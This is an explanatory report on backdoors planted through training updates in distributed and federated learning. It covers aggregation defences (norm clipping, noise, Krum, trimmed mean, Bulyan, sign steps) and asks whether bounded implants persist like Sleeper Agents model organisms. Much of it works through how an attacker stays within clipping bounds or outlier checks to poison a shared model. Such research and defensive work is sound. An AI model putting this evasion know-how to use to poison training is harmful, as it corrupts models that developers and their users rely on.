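# How gradient clipping and Byzantine-robust aggregation limit backdoors planted through training updates, and whether such weak backdoors behave like those in model-organism studies

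## How many machines train one model, and how a backdoor can enter

Distributed training uses many machines to train a single machine-learning model. The model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them in small steps until the model does its task well. When the work is too large for one machine, or when the data are held in places that cannot share them, each machine computes an adjustment from its own portion of the data, and the adjustments are all applied to a shared model. A machine that sends a false adjustment can therefore change everyone's model, even though nobody else has seen the data or computation behind it. An attacker might use this to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern.

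Engineers can limit what any one machine contributes, for instance by shrinking adjustments that are too large or discarding those that look unlike the rest. A dishonest machine can still make small adjustments over many steps, and researchers disagree about whether these can produce a backdoor that matters.

### One round of training

Papers call the machines workers, clients, learners or nodes, but this report calls them all participants. At the start of a round, a coordinating server sends each participant the current weights, w. The participant uses some of its own data to compute how the weights should change to reduce the model's error on that data. It can compute a gradient, which is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the weights should then move a short way in the opposite direction. Or it can train its own copy of the model for a while and report the final weights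 minus the starting weights. In both cases it sends back one vector, called its update, with one entry per weight.

The server then applies an aggregation rule F, a procedure that combines the n updates u₁, …, uₙ into one change, and the model moves:

w_new = w + F(u₁, …, uₙ)

(If the updates are gradients, the server first reverses their sign and multiplies them by a small step size.) The server then sends the new weights to the participants, and the next round begins. F is usually an average. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) used an average weighted in proportion to each participant's number of examples.

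### Where shared training takes place

Developers normally train large models inside one data centre because every step exchanges gradients among all the chips, as Reddy notes in *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026). One company usually runs all the machines, and its everyday worry is that one slow or broken device can hold up the whole cluster.

Exchanging updates between distant sites at every step takes more bandwidth than ordinary links offer. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, needs less because each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps before sending only the accumulated change. In Reddy's simulation, a hub averages the changes from four sites, takes one step and returns the result. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), H can be as high as 500 with only a small loss of performance. *Decoupled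 DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in simulated training across eight data centres, Google's latest version of the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for exchange at every step. Google also used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several AI laboratories already train models across more than one data centre. It is less clear how common this will become. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread training over long distances.

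Exchanging updates rarely also makes it practical for strangers to train a model together over the internet. In INTELLECT-1, which produced a model with 10 billion weights, participants computed alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run, which produced a model with 72 billion weights. Participants could join and leave without anyone's permission, and a validation mechanism checked and rewarded their contributions. The developers then trained the model further for chat. Few real cases come closer to the situation this report considers, in which unknown parties contribute updates and the developer then trains the model further. Such runs are still small by industry standards. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed ones had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest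 models of the time.

DiLoCo took its idea from federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues proposed for phones and tablets because the photographs and typed messages on them are too private to collect. In each round, the server sends the model to a random fraction of the devices and averages the updates they return, while the data stay on the devices. Uploads are slow (McMahan and colleagues assumed 1 megabyte per second or less), and a phone might take part in only a few rounds a day. The data also differ greatly between phones, so honest updates differ too. McMahan and colleagues listed devices that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems they did not address.

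Most experiments on limiting dishonest updates come from federated learning. Their mathematics applies fairly well to the other settings, but their numbers are less transferable. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that federated averaging becomes ordinary data-centre training if every participant takes one step on the same amount of data. But in one much-cited federated experiment, the server chose 100 participants per round from about 83,000, so each was chosen about once every 830 rounds. By contrast, when four sites train a model together, each takes part in every round and supplies a quarter of the average. The models in federated experiments are also tiny by current standards, often with a few million weights.

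### Why a plain average gives no protection

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or a fault. Examples include a phone controlled by malware and a server with a faulty memory chip that returns random numbers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that an average cannot withstand even one such participant.

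The proof takes two lines. Suppose participant n is dishonest and wants the average to equal some vector U of its own choosing. It sends

uₙ = nU − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)

and the server computes

(u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁ + uₙ)/n = nU/n = U.

In a simple example, ten participants train a model with a single parameter, and the server averages their updates. Nine honest participants each send 0.1, for a total of 0.9. The dishonest one wants the average to be −5, so it sends −50.9 and gets exactly that result. The honest majority has no influence on it. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single dishonest participant can do this with any weighted sum that gives every participant a nonzero weight, so weighting participants by how much data they have does not help. The server could give the dishonest participant a weight of zero, but only if it knew which one that was.

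The proof assumes that the dishonest participant knows what the others will send. This is often unrealistic, though a rough guess gives a roughly correct result. The proof also assumes that the server will accept an update of any size, and defences target this second assumption. To move the average by U, the dishonest participant must send an update about n times as long as U. The server can easily compute an update's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norm clipping prevents this total control by scaling down any update whose norm exceeds a set bound.

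Some recent systems have replaced the plain average for other reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) describes a system that averages the lengths and directions of the updates separately, to keep training stable as the number of sites grows. The team tested it against simulated hardware failures at the scale of a million chips or more. A failed site drops out of the average for that step, which is much easier to handle than a site that stays in and sends a carefully chosen update.

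### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

An attacker could use the algebra above just to ruin the model, but the developers would soon notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model still works. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) backdoored an image classifier so that it labelled green cars as birds but classified other pictures normally. The input pattern that sets off the behaviour, here green paint on a car, is called the trigger. They also backdoored a next-word predictor like those in phone keyboards. Its trigger was the opening of a particular sentence, and it then suggested a word the attacker had chosen, such as a brand name.

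The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If the model labels 90 out of 100 pictures of green cars as birds, the rate is 90 per cent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this backdoor accuracy and computed it from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three pictures that the attacker had not trained on. This test is narrow, so a high score does not show that the model would mislabel every green car.

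Their classifier had 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. One dishonest participant, selected for a single round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures. The success rate then fell gradually as honest training continued. The attack used the same arithmetic as Blanchard's proof. The server gave each update a weight of one hundredth, so the attacker sent an update a hundred times as long as the change they wanted.

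For comparison, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also ran a version in which the dishonest participants trained on poisoned pictures and sent the resulting updates without enlarging them. A single such update failed to introduce the backdoor, because averaging diluted it and later rounds erased what remained. The method did work with repeated participation, but the attacker needed 20 per cent of the participants to match what oversized updates achieved with 1 per cent. The comparison suggests that limiting the size of updates makes a backdoor much harder to plant, but not impossible.

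Language models have the same weakness. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that adapt a language model together without a central server. Each organisation passes its adapter, a small set of additional weights, to its neighbours. One dishonest organisation made its neighbours' models refuse prompts that contained a secret trigger, although the neighbours had never trained on a poisoned example. Without a defence, the attack's average success rate on the neighbours' models was between 48 and 63 per cent. The paper's proposed defence, in which each organisation screens the adapters it receives before combining them, reduced the rate to 2.2 per cent or less.

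### What the attacker can and cannot do

The limits can only be judged against stated assumptions about what the attacker can do, which security researchers call a threat model. Suppose that the attacker fully controls a minority of the participants, perhaps only one. The attacker chooses their data and training procedure, can alter their updates before sending them, and can change tactics from one round to the next. The attacker may also know the aggregation rule. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that dishonest participants can see everyone else's updates and work together. This assumption favours the attacker, but it guards against relying on a defence that works only while it stays secret.

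The threat model assumes that the attacker can't control the server, the honest participants, or any training the developer does afterwards. The last assumption may not hold, because outsiders can take part in later training too. INTELLECT-2, a later project from the developers of INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines across an open network for a stage of training that normally comes after the main run. An attacker with machines in both stages would have an easier task than the threat model assumes.

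Attackers also differ in what they want. Blanchard and colleagues consider participants who try to stop the model from learning, and their guarantees concern whether training still converges on a good solution. Someone planting a backdoor wants training to succeed, because a model that performs badly is unlikely to be deployed. An aggregation rule can therefore meet Blanchard and colleagues' standard and still let a backdoor through.

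### The training that comes afterwards

After its main training run, a language model predicts text, and developers train it further before they release it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to produce answers similar to good examples. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to favour the kind that the judges preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a scoring procedure grades its attempts. Epoch AI describes a common form in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training then makes the best-scoring attempts more likely and the worst less likely. Training of any of these kinds is called safety training when its purpose is to make the model helpful and harmless.

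A backdoor planted during the main run must survive the training that follows to do harm in the released model. Its persistence is how much of its attack success rate remains after further training without the attacker. Most evidence about persistence through safety training comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. For example, researchers might train a chatbot to turn hostile whenever it sees a certain code word, then put it through safety training to see whether the hostility remains. Sleeper Agents (2024), the best-known study of this kind, found that such backdoors survived safety training.

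The makers of a model organism control the whole training process and can use as many poisoned examples as they like. An attacker whose updates pass through an aggregation rule can only create a bounded implant, a backdoor built only from updates that each stay within the rule's limits. How strong can a bounded implant become? And can we learn anything about it from findings on heavily trained research backdoors, especially their survival through safety training?

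## Norm clipping: how far one participant can move the model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues called their one-round attack model replacement, because the attacker's chosen weights take the place of the shared ones. Their server adds up the updates it receives and multiplies the sum by η/n, where n is the number of participants and η, the server rate, controls how strongly the server applies the result. If the model has weights w and the attacker wants it to have weights X, the attacker sends

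u = (n/η)(X − w)

After the server multiplies the updates by η/n, the model ends up close to X, because late in training the honest updates point in many different directions and largely cancel. For the image classifier, n/η was 100, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. The word predictor had about 80,000 participants and a server rate of 800, so n/η was again 100. A smaller multiplier also gave high backdoor accuracy on the word predictor, so blocking only the most extreme updates would not have stopped the attack.

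Norm clipping removes the enlargement. Before averaging, the server replaces each update u with

clip(u) = u · min(1, M/‖u‖)

where ‖u‖ is the update's norm and M is the bound. Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction. With a bound of 3, for example, the update (6, 8) has norm 10 and becomes (1.8, 2.4). A server could instead throw long updates away, but *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) points out that this makes no difference against an attacker who knows the bound and stays within it.

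### The reach of a clipped participant

Suppose that all n participants take part in every round. The new weights are

w_new = w + (η/n)(clip(u₁) + … + clip(uₙ))

Each term in the brackets has length at most M, so one attacker moves the model by at most ηM/n per round. The length of a sum of vectors can't exceed the sum of their lengths, so over T rounds the attacker moves the model by at most ηTM/n. The attacker reaches this limit only by taking part in every round with a clipped update that has length M and always points in the same direction. If k participants collude, the limit is k times as large.

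With 30 participants, a clipping bound of 3 and a server rate of 1, one attacker can move the model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round. If the attacker's target weights are at distance 5, reaching them takes at least 50 rounds. Without clipping, the attacker could reach them in one round with an update of length 150.

An attacker's reach depends heavily on the number of participants. If the server picks only some of them each round and averages over those, each chosen update counts for more, but an attacker is chosen less often. The two effects cancel, so the expected reach is still ηTM/n. Over 10,000 rounds with a bound of 3 and a rate of 1, one phone among 83,000 has an expected reach of about 0.36, while one of four sites training a model together has a reach of 7,500.

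The formula includes only the attacker's own updates. Honest participants then train from the weights the attacker has shifted, and their updates may undo some of the shift.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the norm of the enlarged update that gave high backdoor accuracy for several versions of one trigger sentence. The norm was 53.3 when the sentence ended in "is" and the planted next word was "delicious". Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" reduced it to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. A backdoor therefore needs a smaller update when its trigger is unusual and its target word is common. The measured updates were 80 times as large as the changes the attacker wanted, so the changes themselves had norms of only about 0.3 to 1.1.

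The paper's later clipping experiments mostly used a bound of 15. If clipped updates added up without loss, two would move the model as far as the smallest of these backdoor updates, and six would move it as far as the largest. On this rough arithmetic, a backdoor that one participant could plant in one round would take a few participants or a few rounds with clipping at 15. The word predictor had 10 million weights, and there is no reason to expect the same distances in a large language model.

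### The cost of a tight bound

The server could choose a much smaller M, but clipping also shortens honest updates. Participants whose data differ most from everyone else's often send the longest updates, so clipping shortens theirs the most.

A smaller bound also slows training, which gives the attacker more rounds. If honest training has to move the model a distance D from its starting point, and no round can move it further than ηM, training takes at least D/(ηM) rounds. In that many rounds, one attacker can move the model up to D/n, which doesn't depend on M. Halving M and training for twice as long therefore doesn't change how far the attacker can move the model in total. A tighter bound reduces that distance only if the earlier bound was looser than honest updates needed, or if the developer accepts a less trained model.

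Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this trade-off when they combined clipping with random noise. With 1,000 participants per round, the attack stayed effective when the attacker controlled at least 50 of them, although for five of the ten trigger sentences the backdoored model lay outside the bound of 15. Lower bounds and stronger noise stopped the attack but greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports the same trade-off for an attacker who scales every update exactly to the bound. At every bound that left the model usable, one such participant could defeat the defence.

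A bound that suits the start of training may also be too loose at the end. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) notes that honest updates get shorter as training proceeds. In the example with 30 participants, if the honest updates have shrunk to length 0.5 while the bound is still 3, the attacker's update can be six times as long as anyone else's.

The server can avoid this by using the median norm of each round's updates as the bound. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) explains that dishonest participants can't control the median while they are in the minority, even if they see every update. It cites earlier work in which the median worked well across a range of tasks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rejected the median because it greatly reduced their model's accuracy, so the loss of accuracy seems to depend on the task and on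 how much the participants' data differ.

Another approach clips the change in a participant's gradient from one round to the next, which also tends to shrink as training settles. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that this protects convergence even when only some participants take part in each round. The guarantee covers attackers who try to disrupt training, but not backdoors.

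### Why a limit on updates may not limit the model

The reach formula assumes that the server clips each update separately and adds the average directly to the weights, which training systems often don't do.

Ordinary language-model training clips gradients only after averaging them across all machines. This keeps an unusual batch of data from destabilising the run but does not limit one participant's share of the update. Suppose the server in the example clips only the average, to length 3, and one participant sends an update thousands of times longer than the others. The average then points almost exactly in the direction that participant chose, and clipping preserves that direction. The participant now controls nearly all of a step of length 3 and can cover the distance of 5 in two rounds, whereas clipping each update separately would have limited its contribution to 0.1 per round.

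*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) distinguishes the aggregation rule, which controls what participants submit, from the optimiser, which turns the combined gradient into a change in the weights and controls the size and shape of that change.

Adam and its variant AdamW, the standard optimisers for large models, adjust the step for each weight separately. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it changes the weight by about α·m/√v, where α is a small step size. Suppose one weight's gradients are usually about 1 in size and another's are usually about 0.001, with signs that vary from round to round. A dishonest participant who shifts the average gradient by 0.001 every round has almost no effect on the first weight, but the same shift moves the second by most of a full step because Adam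 divides by the weight's typical gradient size. The two shifts have the same norm, so clipping limits them equally. Adam also limits damage, since even a huge gradient moves a weight by only a few times α.

Muon, a newer optimiser that performs well on language models, rescales the combined update to each weight matrix so that all its independent directions have equal strength. The model can then move as far in a direction that the honest updates barely support as in one they all support. This does not necessarily help attackers. Malinovsky and colleagues combined Muon with robust aggregation in simulated training of small image classifiers and a 38-million-weight language model. Under attack, these models performed better than those trained with plain gradient steps. But the experiments measured ordinary accuracy and text prediction, which a successful backdoor barely changes.

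### Sign steps and the Gauntlet run

Some systems keep only the sign of the combined update, so each weight moves up or down by the same fixed amount. If 14 honest participants' contributions to one weight total +0.02 and a dishonest participant contributes −0.03, the sum becomes −0.01 and the weight takes a full step in the opposite direction. If the honest contributions total +1.4, the same −0.03 has no effect.

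*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that pays anyone on the internet for useful updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. In each round, Gauntlet took the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants and rescaled them to the same length, so that no participant could dominate the average. It then averaged them equally and kept only the sign of each entry in the result.

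Compared with a plain average, the sign step reduces a dishonest participant's influence where honest participants agree and increases it where they don't. Suppose that all 15 contributions to a weight are equal in size, so that only their signs count. If the 14 honest signs are as random as coin flips, they split seven to seven for about 21 per cent of the weights, and the dishonest participant decides those. If each honest participant has a 60 per cent chance of getting the sign right, the share is about 16 per cent. At 90 per cent it is only about 0.02 per cent. A plain average would give the same participant a fifteenth of the influence, or about 7 per cent, over every weight.

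Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, analyse a related method in which participants send only signs and the majority decides. They prove that training still converges if the dishonest share of participants is below

1 − 1/(2p)

where p is the probability that an honest participant gets a sign right. The limit is 44 per cent when p is 0.9 and 17 per cent when p is 0.6, and it falls to zero as p approaches one half. This happens where the true gradient is small compared with the noise in it. Because the vote discards sizes, the worst that dishonest participants can do to convergence is to vote for the wrong sign everywhere.

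Someone planting a backdoor might not need to outweigh the honest participants' updates. Honest data contain few or no inputs with the trigger, so honest updates may not consistently push some of the weights a backdoor would use in any one direction. This is plausible, but Lidin and colleagues did not test it. They simulated a participant with an out-of-date model and one that processed extra data.

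Gauntlet also scores participants by how much their updates reduce the model's error on a sample of data, and drops those who score badly. The validators could check five participants per round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour could escape the scoring, and that a bad update could enter the model before the system reduced its sender's weight.

Limiting the updates did little harm to the model in this run. In simulations with only cooperative participants, rescaling did not affect convergence, and the finished model scored about the same on standard tests as one trained conventionally with AdamW. Tight limits harmed Bagdasaryan and colleagues' models much more, probably because the participants' data differed. Gauntlet's participants drew on one shared dataset, so Lidin and colleagues expected honest updates to have similar lengths. Multi-site language-model training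 may therefore tolerate tighter limits than federated learning on phones.

### Practice in 2026

*Covenant-72B* also used Gauntlet but combined the updates differently. Each participant trained with AdamW for 30 steps and sent the resulting change. The system scaled these changes relative to their median norm, averaged them and applied the average at a server rate of 1. Because each participant ran AdamW locally and no sign step followed the averaging, the reach formula applies fairly directly, with the median norm in place of M. When progress slowed late in training, *Covenant-72B* lowered the server rate to 0.65, which also cut each participant's reach per round by 35 per cent.

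By the time of that change, however, the run had completed about 110,000 local steps, or nearly 3,700 rounds. If each round had 20 contributors, someone who kept scoring well enough to contribute to every round could have moved the model by up to about 180 times the median update length.

The reach formula does not fit every current system. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run in which 330 machines trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. The system divided the model into seven consecutive stages, and each machine held only one. Machines passed intermediate results from stage to stage, and those holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small fraction of their weights. A dishonest machine could affect the others through both the results it passed on and the averaging, so clipping whole-model updates would not cover everything it sent.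 The system instead verifies the software of joining machines and monitors their gradients before clipping.

### What clipping with noise can guarantee

Clipping alone limits how far an attacker can move the model, but a small move might still be enough to plant a backdoor. Adding random noise blurs the difference between a model trained with the attacker and one trained without. If the two are similar enough, it is possible to prove that they give the same answer.

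Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, used this idea to give the first general guarantee against backdoors in federated learning. After each round, their server clips the weights of the whole model, not the individual updates, and adds noise. When training ends, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and lets them vote on each test input. For each input, the method computes a certified radius. If the attacker's changes to the training examples, such as an added pattern of pixels, are smaller than this radius, the vote has the same winner as it would have had with clean training data. For R identical attackers among N equally weighted participants, the radius is proportional to

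σN / (R γ r √Q)

Here σ is the amount of noise in the attacked round, γ is the factor by which the attackers enlarge their updates, and r is the poisoned share of their data. Doubling the number of attackers halves the radius. Q starts at 1 and shrinks with each honest round after the attack, so later training strengthens the guarantee. The rate depends on the ratio of the clipping bound to the noise. At a ratio of 3, a hundred honest rounds increase the radius by about 14 per cent, while at a ratio of 5 the increase is negligible.

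The proof assumes that the attackers all strike in one round. For repeated attacks, Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest applying the analysis again for each attack period. But an attacker who strikes in every round would leave no honest rounds to shrink Q, and the effects of the attacks would accumulate. A bounded implant involves this kind of sustained attack, so the guarantee is weakest where it would be most useful. The proof also requires a convex loss, meaning an error surface with a single valley. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the paper's experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler model.

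Noise can also make the model less accurate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a stronger attack. Adding enough noise to defeat the attack in most rounds cut the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by nearly half.

A different guarantee covers attackers who take part throughout training. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, clip each participant's update and add noise to the sum. This gives differential privacy, which limits how much one participant can affect the outcome. Apart from a small allowance δ, replacing everything one participant does can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. With k attackers, the maximum factor becomes e^(kε).

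Suppose that the model gives its preferred answer an average confidence of F₁ and the runner-up F₂. If δ is negligible, attackers can't change the answer while their number is below

K = (1/2ε) ln(F₁/F₂)

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.05, K is 2.9 when ε is 0.5, so the guarantee covers two attackers. When ε is 2, K is 0.7 and the guarantee covers none. Xie, Li and colleagues also give a limit on how far attackers can reduce the model's error on the backdoor task. When ε is 1, one attacker can reduce the error to no less than about 37 per cent of its original value, but five can reduce it to less than 1 per cent, so the limit gives almost no protection against five attackers.

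Every additional round also increases ε unless the server adds more noise. More noise does not always help, because it makes the model less confident and brings F₁ and F₂ closer together. Nguyen and colleagues therefore try to reduce the noise they need by first filtering out suspicious updates and clipping the rest.

The noise is especially large relative to the updates when a few sites train a large model. The server adds noise to every weight and divides the total by the number of participants, so averaging reduces the noise far more with thousands of phones than with a few sites. Take 30 participants, a bound of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 3 on each weight of a model the size of Gauntlet's. After averaging, the noise vector has a length of about 3,500, while the average update is no longer than 3. This comparison overstates the damage because random noise partly cancels over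 many rounds. Still, Xie, Li and colleagues tested their guarantees on small image datasets and tweets, and the noise vector grows with the number of weights while the bound on the updates does not.

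## Krum, trimmed means and anomaly checks: how far an update may stray from the honest ones

Norm clipping is applied to each update separately, so an update of ordinary length passes even if no honest participant's update points in the same direction. A server can also compare the updates with one another and discard those that differ too much from the majority. An attacker then has to stay close to the honest updates, but in a model with many weights, an update that counts as close can still differ from them considerably.

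### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum in the same paper that proved averaging unsafe. They first considered two simpler rules. In the first, the server chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This withstands one dishonest participant but not two, because one can send a distant vector that drags the centre of all the updates towards it, and the other can send a vector at that centre. In the second, the server examines every group of n − f updates, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of dishonest ones it wants to tolerate, and keeps the most compact group. This is more robust but far too slow, since there are about 17 trillion groups with 100 participants and f = 10.

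Krum avoids both problems by counting only the distances to an update's nearest neighbours:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. This sum is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

Suppose five participants train a model with one weight, and the server sets f to 1, so each score uses the two nearest updates. Four honest participants send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and a dishonest one sends −5.

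| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 33.64 + 36 | 69.64 |

Krum applies 1.0, whereas a plain average would have given −0.14, which has the wrong sign. MultiKrum, a common variant, averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4 it gives 1.075, the average of the honest updates.

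Krum requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the total number of participants and f is the number of dishonest ones, so tolerating one dishonest participant takes at least five in total.

### The trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, treats each weight separately. The server sorts the n values it has received for that weight, removes the f largest and f smallest, and averages the rest. In the example, it removes −5 and 1.4 and averages 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 to get about 0.97.

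If the dishonest participant had sent 0.8 instead of −5, the result would have been the same. An extreme value moves the average no further than a value at the edge of the honest range, but a value inside that range can still pull the average towards it. Here the attacker shifts the result from 1.075 to 0.97.

The two rules have different weaknesses. Krum measures only the total distance between updates, so it can't distinguish an update that differs slightly in every weight from one that differs greatly in a single weight. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, argued that convergence is therefore too weak a standard, and proposed a combined rule called Bulyan. It runs Krum repeatedly to pick n − 2f candidates and then, for each weight, averages the candidates' values nearest the median. This prevents large changes to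 single weights but requires at least 4f + 3 participants, or seven to tolerate one malicious participant.

### Measuring robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a way to compare such rules. Let S be any group of n − f updates, which could be the honest ones, and let x̄ be their average. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, whatever the updates are and whichever group is honest,

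‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

The left side is the squared error of the rule, and the bracket on the right measures how much the honest updates differ from one another. If κ is 4, the rule's output can be at most twice as far from the honest average as a typical honest update is. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), because the server cannot identify which of the possible groups is honest.

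Allouah and colleagues' analysis gives Krum a κ of at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, reduced the 6 to about 5.8 and gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust at all, although practitioners had long preferred it. The best limit for MultiKrum comes from averaging as many updates as possible, so that m = n − f. With 100 participants and f = 10, the formulas give these values:

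| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| MultiKrum, m = 90 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |

Krum's κ stays near 1 or above even when very few participants are dishonest, because a single honest update is a poor estimate of the average. The trimmed mean does better because its κ is close to the minimum, apart from a constant factor, and approaches zero as the share of dishonest participants does.

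None of these formulas contains d, the number of weights. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that the definition hides the effect of dimension, which enters through the spread of the honest updates.

### The room that remains

Suppose each honest update is a common vector g plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates, and the noise is independent across coordinates and participants. The squared distance from an honest update to g is then about dσ². The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ², because both contain noise, so they lie about σ√(2d) apart.

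Now suppose that an attacker sends a vector at distance r from g. Its squared distance to each honest update is about r² + dσ², which is no more than 2dσ² as long as

r ≤ √d · σ

The attacker's update then scores no worse than an honest one. For a model with a billion weights and σ = 10⁻⁴, √d·σ is about 3.2, so the attacker can move the model by about 3.2 in a direction of its choice, even though honest values for any one weight differ by only about 0.0001.

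Random variation in the distances has little effect on this threshold. With a billion independent coordinates, the squared distances between honest pairs typically differ from their average by less than 0.01%. Colluding attackers can stray further, because identical updates are at distance zero from each other, which lowers their scores. If 12 out of 51 participants collude, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.36√d·σ.

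Real noise is correlated across coordinates, which leaves the average distances unchanged but makes individual distances vary more, so an attacker near the threshold would be less sure of passing. When participants have different kinds of data, their updates spread more widely than σ indicates, which lets the attacker's update stray further.

The attacker's influence also depends on how the server combines the updates it accepts. Krum applies a single update in full, so if it selects the attacker's, the model shifts by the full 3.2. The reach calculation for norm clipping divides each participant's push by n. MultiKrum averages the m updates it selects, so it divides the push by m, which can be close to n. With 30 participants and m = 29, one attacker's shift of 3.2 moves the average by about 0.11.

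An honest update chosen by Krum also lies about 3.2 from g, but in a random direction each time. Random errors of that size partly cancel, so over 100 rounds they add up to about 32. If an attacker always pushes in the same direction and is chosen every round, the errors add up to 320.

Krum's original guarantee doesn't close this gap. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's choice points roughly along the true gradient on average, but only if the gradient is much longer than the noise. For 51 participants with f = 12, their formula requires the gradient to be more than 23 times as long as √d·σ, which means a length of about 74 in the example. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* that no rule can meet such a condition throughout training if honest participants add noise to protect their privacy, because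 the gradient shrinks towards zero near a solution and the added noise doesn't. The privacy noise that supports some backdoor guarantees can therefore weaken a rule based on distances.

If each participant averages its gradient over 100 times as many examples, σ falls by a factor of ten, and so does the distance an attacker's update may stray from the honest ones. This helps developers of large language models because they use very large batches.

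### An experimental test

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed that this much room is enough for a backdoor. They trained small image classifiers with 51 participants, 12 of them dishonest. The dishonest participants kept every weight within 0.2σ of the average, where σ is that weight's standard deviation across participants. Their updates were therefore at most a fifth of the distance √d·σ from the average. They did not need to see anyone else's update, because 12 machines with similar data gave a good enough estimate of the average and the spread.

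The trigger was a bright square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of a picture. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits, using a network with about 80,000 weights, and on small colour photographs, using one with about a million. The table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures and the attack success rate, both in per cent:

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs |
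|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Plain average | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

Plain averaging resisted the attack best because it diluted the attackers' updates with 39 honest ones. The robust rules made the attack stronger by discarding honest updates that lay further from the centre than the malicious ones. Plain averaging still fails completely against oversized updates. It can also fail against small ones. The backdoor's success rate on digits rose to 100 per cent under plain averaging when the attackers were allowed shifts of up to 1σ and gave the backdoor more weight in their training.

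These results show that rejecting outliers, as Krum, trimming and Bulyan do, is not enough to prevent backdoors. They are weaker evidence about large models, because nearly a quarter of the participants were dishonest and took part in every round, and the photograph classifier was weak even without an attack. Baruch and colleagues also measured the backdoor while the attackers were still taking part, so they did not test whether it would persist after they left. The attack lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points on photographs, which a developer who knew what to expect might notice, and by less than one point on digits.

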